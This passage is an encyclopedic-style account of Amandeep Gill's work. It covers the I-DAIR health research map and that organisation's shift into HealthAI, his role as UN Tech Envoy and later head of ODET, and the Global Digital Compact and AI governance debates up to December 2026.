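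The team first drew up a classification with five main headings, such as the purpose of a medical device and the technologies behind it. PatSnap, a patent analysis company, supplied cleaned-up data from public databases. The search covered about 1.5 million publications in closely related fields, such as health informatics, another 22 million in general medicine and other specialties, and about 820,000 patents. About 93,000 publications and 27,000 patents matched.

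Low- and middle-income countries had about as many patents as rich ones (13,843 and 13,591) only because China accounted for 10,387 of theirs. Africa and the Middle East together had 14, a count that seems to exclude Israel. The United States led in publications, with about a quarter of the world total.

The patent figures are inconsistent. One chapter gives China 47% of all patents, while the counts in another work out at 38%. The 2021 annual report repeats the higher figure and presents the map's figure for the American share of publications as the American share of patents. The main finding still holds, because China and the United States together have well over half the patents on either count. However, a patent does not show that anyone uses the invention. The map also counts research output, not patient records, so it supports I-DAIR's claim that research is concentrated but does not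 test its claim that data is too.

A second part of the map compared national digital health strategies, starting with about twenty countries. I-DAIR and another patent-analysis company, XLPAT, searched online for answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, in a group of questions worth 25 points, a country with a federal health insurance fund got six points and went on to the next question, while a country without one scored zero for the whole group. Software then sorted the countries into six "continents" according to their present systems and their plans.

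I-DAIR wanted to avoid another ranking, but most of its continents still form one, with names like "low balanced" and "high balanced". The scoring also treated missing information as a "no". Colombia scored poorly on future plans largely because the researchers could not find the data, so the scores partly measure how much a government puts online.

### What I-DAIR had done by mid-2022

The map was I-DAIR's most complete product when Gill left. The other main projects had mostly produced plans, working groups and surveys. The table draws on the 2021 report and on I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2022* (2022), which does not always give the month of an event.

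| Project | Work done by about mid-2022 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Global Research Map | First version, with a public website | Yearly updates and editions on particular subjects |
| Pandemic response | A research agenda from 32 experts in 17 countries; a cost calculator | Shared digital tools for small and poorer states |
| Open Health | Visits to communities in Punjab and Nagaland, India | A randomised trial in India and Kenya |
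| Research infrastructure | Design of an "AI lab in a box" and, during 2022, one working unit in Geneva | Linked units in Kenya, Tunisia and India |
| Antibiotic resistance | Interviews with doctors in Singapore and India during 2022 | An AI system to advise on prescriptions |
| Digital health skills | Working groups with the World Health Organization (WHO), from March 2022 | An agreed list of the skills that health workers need |

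The Open Health trial did not go ahead as planned. Punjab's health secretary asked I-DAIR to focus instead on the mental health of children and young people, and the new project was due to start in January 2023. Gill's original idea of a "distributed CERN" was still untried at the end of 2022. The federated research infrastructure it depended on needed at least two sites, and I-DAIR had one, which its own staff had tested on pandemic predictions.

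Gill also helped draft UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in November 2021. His biography on GESDA's site, *Amandeep Gill*, does not mention this work but lists him as a commissioner on Governing Health Futures 2030, a joint commission of *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* on growing up in a digital world. In a comment on the commission's website, Gill wrote that the pandemic had shown why global health should be among the highest priorities for governments working together.

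I-DAIR's best-known praise came later from Sarah Neville of the *Financial Times*, who wrote that Singapore and India had kept control of their data on antibiotic resistance but agreed to share them for research, and were developing an algorithm together. I-DAIR quotes this in its 2022 report, but on the same page it describes the project's completed first phase as interviews with doctors about whether they would accept an AI system for prescribing. Neville seems to have described what the project was meant to become. The newspaper also had a connection to Gill, having co-sponsored the commission on which he sat.

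Other praise came from people with closer ties to I-DAIR. Speakers who praised the map at its launch included a representative of Fondation Botnar, which had paid for it, and Christoph Benn, an I-DAIR adviser who later chaired its board. None of this is an independent evaluation. In fairness, Gill had written in the 2021 report that the focus was "justifiably" on building the platform, its governance and its partnerships, with only an "early harvest" of research. Less than three years, most of it during a pandemic, is also a short time to persuade hospitals in several countries to connect their data.

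### From I-DAIR to HealthAI

As Gill left in July 2022, I-DAIR signed a memorandum with the WHO on capacity building and AI ethics. Canada's International Development Research Centre gave it 1.2 million Canadian dollars over four years to work out how poorer countries could apply existing principles for responsible AI. Mehdi Snène, the research director, took over as acting chief executive. Benn chaired the nine-member board, which first met in September and included the WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan. I-DAIR registered under Swiss law in October and became operational as an independent foundation on 1 February 2023.

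Some of the work begun under Gill then produced results. I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records that a research unit was installed at an institute in Nairobi, with software that let public health researchers train models without writing code. In a study across nine countries, 2,912 people were asked about taking part in research on disease outbreaks.

But the organisation was already changing direction. Ricardo Baptista Leite, a doctor and former member of the Portuguese parliament, became chief executive in May 2023 and held a strategy retreat with the staff in June. On 23 October I-DAIR renamed itself HealthAI, the Global Agency for Responsible AI in Health. It ended several projects and adapted others to a new purpose, helping governments regulate medical AI. The Global Health Network attributed the change to weak governance, which it said was adding to the risks and discouraging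 countries from adopting useful systems.

According to Digital Watch's *HealthAI*, the organisation helps countries apply international standards through a network of regulators and a community of practice, so that national authorities can check AI products themselves. It does not write the standards. Its plan for 2024 to 2026 began with training materials and advice, moved on to "simulation labs", and was to end with the first certificates for regulatory bodies and a public list of AI health products.

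This is much closer to Gill's three-tier scheme than to a shared laboratory, with the WHO setting norms and national regulators enforcing them. It also avoids the hardest part of the original plan, linking hospital records across borders, because regulators can learn from their counterparts abroad without doing so.

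## Appointment as Tech Envoy and the office since 2022

In July 2022, the UN post for which Gill left I-DAIR was about eighteen months old and had lacked a permanent holder for nearly all of that time. Guterres had promised a technology envoy in 2019 and described the job in his 2020 roadmap. Under that description, quoted in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy would advise the UN's senior leadership on technology trends and serve as an "advocate and focal point for digital cooperation". Many UN bodies worked on some part of the subject, and outsiders had to work out which one to approach. The envoy would give governments, companies and civil society a first point of contact.

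### The first envoy and the acting envoy

On 22 January 2021 Guterres gave the post to Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a Chilean who had worked for the UN since 1988 and had just run its 75th anniversary. The United Nations' *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile* gives his main task as carrying out the roadmap. Five days later the UN put Hochschild on paid leave while it investigated complaints about his conduct towards staff. A year later, the spokesman announced in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* that the inquiry was over and Hochschild had been "separated from service", but kept the findings confidential. According to the Associated Press, Hochschild replied that press allegations had not held up in the investigation, and apologised to those who had found him overbearing.

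The post stayed empty mainly because Guterres apparently could not name a replacement until the inquiry ended, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021). Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Italian assistant secretary-general in the UN's economic and social department, ran the office in the meantime with three people from the anniversary team. She formally became acting envoy on 26 January 2022, the day of the spokesman's announcement. *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a compilation by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists early work on a Global Digital Compact among her tasks. Guterres had proposed the compact, a set of shared principles, in 2021.

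Funding was another difficulty, because the UN's regular budget did not cover the post and European governments and foundations paid for most of it. UN sources told PassBlue that Guterres would prefer a candidate who brought long-term funding, or one popular enough for the General Assembly to pay. Several European countries wanted the job for one of their own and hoped to use it to press for regulation. States had also complained about the first appointment, because Hochschild had little background in technology and Guterres had not asked them for candidates in the usual way. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups, had asked Guterres in October 2020 for an open process and an envoy who knew the subject.

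### Gill's appointment

Gill met the second of those requests. The United Nations announced his appointment on 10 June in *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). According to NDTV's *UN Chief Appoints Indian Diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill As Envoy On Technology* (2022), the UN called him a "thought leader on digital technology" who understood how to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and the environment that UN members set for 2030. The UN also credited him with the digital cooperation panel's report, I-DAIR, work on UNESCO's AI ethics text and "high-impact international consensus recommendations" on autonomous weapons. "High-impact" is a generous description of those recommendations, which were ten non-binding principles.

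The post carried the rank of Under-Secretary-General, one step above Spatolisano's, and a place in Guterres's senior leadership team. Gill started in New York on 18 July.

The consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported that people had expected a European to get the job but that the choice of Gill was "well-received", though it named no governments. Civil society groups welcomed Gill but were less positive about how Guterres had chosen him. APC complained that it had not received timely information about the process, and asked the new envoy to let civil society take part in drafting the Compact. In August a hundred groups wrote to Gill with a similar request. The UN had no office to oversee its partnerships with technology companies, so they also asked him to make sure that new ones were transparent. His mandate gave him no authority to do that, though he could raise the matter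 with Guterres.

### What the envoy can and cannot do

Gill described the job in the Carnegie Council interview of February 2023. He was to be a "single window" into the UN for companies and civil society groups, and to get UN agencies to work together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, works on internet access, while the UN Development Programme helps governments use digital technology. Gill divided his work into governance, which meant preventing misuse and stopping the internet from breaking up into separate networks, and development, which meant using the technology to reach the Sustainable Development Goals. He was not responsible for the UN's own computers or cybersecurity.

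One early project was a "common blueprint" for governments that were moving services online. Gill's office was combining several agencies' existing tools, including one to assess how ready a country was and another for electronic commerce, into a single guide. This depended on the agencies' cooperation. When Wallach, the interviewer, asked whether Gill was in charge of such teams, Gill said he was not and described his office as a service to them. Devex's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* describes the office as coordinating "with full respect for the mandates of different United Nations entities". If two agencies run competing projects, the envoy can bring them together or tell Guterres, but cannot order either one to stop.

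He has no authority over states either. The envoy can consult people, circulate ideas and prepare a negotiation, but governments negotiate the text and decide whether to follow it. Gill had chaired the first formal talks on autonomous weapons, but his post as envoy does not cover them. He told Wallach that military and security questions were "no longer my remit", since the UN's disarmament office supports the weapons talks.

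As a coordinator without powers, the envoy depends on persuasion and the Secretary-General's backing. Gill seemed to know where he would need to persuade people. In the interview, he asked how many data scientists the UN had, and whether its agencies were competing for money and pursuing similar ideas separately.

### Wallach's doubts and Gill's answers

Because he had doubts about powerful companies and ill-informed governments, Wallach said that if the UN could not act in time, people would have to build something outside it or in partnership with it.

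Gill answered that no other forum includes every country. UN members can also judge a new technology against standards they have already accepted, chiefly the human rights treaties and the Sustainable Development Goals. A good rule that applies in one rich region does little for the next billion people to come online, most of whom live in Africa, South Asia and Latin America. He conceded that the UN still reflects the world of 1945 and that the Security Council needs reform.

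Wallach also worried about timing. Companies and armies adopt new technologies quickly, and it then becomes very hard to change them, so a government that waits for a perfect agreement may end up with none that matters. Gill's reply was to put off treaties. He described the method of the weapons talks as "you get what you can and then you build on top of that", and he planned to use it again. The digital compact would work like the compacts UN members had already agreed on migration and on refugees, which restate existing norms and set up large meetings every few years to discuss progress. Just before he took office, he told Swissinfo in *‘If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy’* that the "soft pressure" of regular meetings would help make governments and companies apply what they had agreed.

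Gill's scheme for military AI relied on the same kind of peer pressure, and this has the same weakness. It answers Wallach's point about speed better than his point about power. A non-binding text is quicker to produce than a treaty, though the Compact still took about nineteen months from its organisers' first meeting. But companies that can ignore most governments can also decline to take part or disregard what is agreed. Gill himself warned that people would tire of principles if nobody put them into practice.

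### The advisory body on AI

Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that he would convene an advisory board to set out options for governing AI worldwide. Like Gill in 2020, he noted that software is harder to trace than nuclear material. In the speech, which CAIDP reproduces, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only reviews the science.

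The High-level Advisory Body on AI began work that October. Gill was a member, according to an OECD speaker profile, and also sat on Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board. States did not have to accept the body's recommendations. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in 2024.

Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the report with moving the debate from principles to the design of institutions, and with helping to bring about a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. They have an interest in saying so, since they work for CAIDP, which had proposed such a panel to the advisory body and believes its proposal influenced the report. Still, both institutions now exist, whereas most recommendations of UN advisory bodies are not carried out. Of Guterres's three models, the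 panel is closest to the one for climate change, since it assesses evidence and has no power to inspect anyone.

### The Global Digital Compact

Gill had hoped that the Compact would become "the document of reference" for countries unsure whose approach to follow. He told Swissinfo that China and the European Union were passing laws while the United States let companies lead through industry standards, and that this confused governments still struggling to put their services online.

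States then took over the process. Two ambassadors, at first from Sweden and Rwanda and later from Sweden and Zambia, led the consultations and then the negotiations. Gill's office gathered views and supplied background. In the Carnegie Council interview, he said the subjects Guterres wanted the Compact to cover included an internet connection for every school and clinic, protection from online harm, people's control over their own data, and AI. Gill was particularly keen on "data commons", in which countries would pool data sets, computing power and trained people to work on problems such as developing crops that can survive climate change. I-DAIR had tried something similar for health.

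The General Assembly adopted the Compact, which is not binding, without a vote in September 2024. In it, member states promised to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI, and the Assembly settled the details of both in August 2025.

### From envoy's office to ODET

Member states also asked for a more permanent office to be built from the envoy's office. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) began work on 1 January 2025 with Gill at its head. His title became Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but his rank did not change. According to ODET's *Who we are*, he guides the Compact's implementation, advises UN leaders and coordinates work across the organisation.

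Most of this was already Gill's job, but the mandate now came from a different source. In 2022 he was carrying out a roadmap written for one Secretary-General. Since 2025 he has been able to cite a text that the General Assembly adopted, which should carry more weight with agencies, although it still does not let him direct them.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) also works directly with governments. Its *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, the programme for a one-day event in New York on 21 September 2026, lists the launch of its Blueprint for National AI Strategies, an interactive guide that takes a government from deciding to have a strategy to producing a costed one. Lesotho was the first country to use it, beginning with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. Mehdi Snène, a former research director of I-DAIR who now advised ODET, was scheduled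 to demonstrate it.

A Microsoft director moderated the same session, and an executive of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, sat on the panel. A minister looking for computing power has good reason to meet both. But civil society groups had wanted Gill to watch the UN's dealings with this sort of company, and the session put his office close to two of them.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

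The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments sent delegations, and a junior foreign minister was to lead India's, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The co-chairs were also diplomats representing states, one of them El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. Gill no longer represented a country and did not chair the meeting, but his office supported it and the scientific panel.

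The scientific panel released its preliminary report there. Hickok and colleagues write that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a scheme to make AI's environmental costs more transparent, a network to train people in poorer countries, and a Global Fund for AI. By September, governments had nominated training centres in more than twenty countries. The UN wanted three billion dollars for the fund, which was still a proposal.

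### Criticism of the Compact and the office's reach

In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) writes that the UN's various projects on AI, data and internet access "share a secretariat, but little else". Schoemaker heads work on digital technology at a research centre of the UN's university and wants the UN to succeed. His criticism is uncomfortable for Gill's office, whose main job inside the UN is coordination, though only the Secretary-General and the member states can give the projects a common purpose.

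Much of the activity is also happening outside the UN. In the same month as the Geneva meeting, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States leads a separate effort, Pax Silica, to coordinate the supply of materials for AI computing. The OECD, the G7 and a network of AI safety institutes have their own principles or programmes. If the two countries that matter most to AI prefer bodies they lead, the UN may end up discussing decisions that others have already made.

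Schoemaker replies, much as Gill did to Wallach, that each of the other bodies chooses its own members, so a country outside has no say, and a poor country may have to accept another's technical standards to get in. He notes that the states with the least leverage defend the UN most strongly. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said in July that the next divide would increasingly be about "access to the capacity to shape technology".

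The reply is sound but incomplete, because a seat at the UN is of little use to a government that cannot afford to send anyone or whose ministries have no experts to form a position. Schoemaker says the means to help such governments are limited. He also recommends regular peer review, which the UN already uses for human rights but which formal digital governance lacks. Gill had wanted the Compact to lead to meetings at which governments would face soft pressure to keep their commitments. Four years later the meetings had begun, but there was no procedure for checking what anyone had done.

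### The position in December 2026

Member states will review the Compact in 2027. They have promised "meaningful participation of all stakeholders", but the President of the General Assembly will appoint two or more diplomats to run the process. The scope of the review has not been decided. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker wants a wide one that also looks at how the rival bodies fit together, because no other forum lets every affected country judge them by the same standard.

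It is less clear who will lead the UN by then. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and a successor should take office the next day. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a candidate. Rebeca Grynspan, the UN's trade chief, had the support of 11 of the Council's 15 members in the latest poll, but two of the four against her were permanent members, who can veto a candidate. Some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker. Whoever takes over will also inherit a UN that has lost much of its American funding.

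A new Secretary-General normally chooses a new senior team. Gill was still Special Envoy in September 2026, and by early December there was no public word on whether he would stay.
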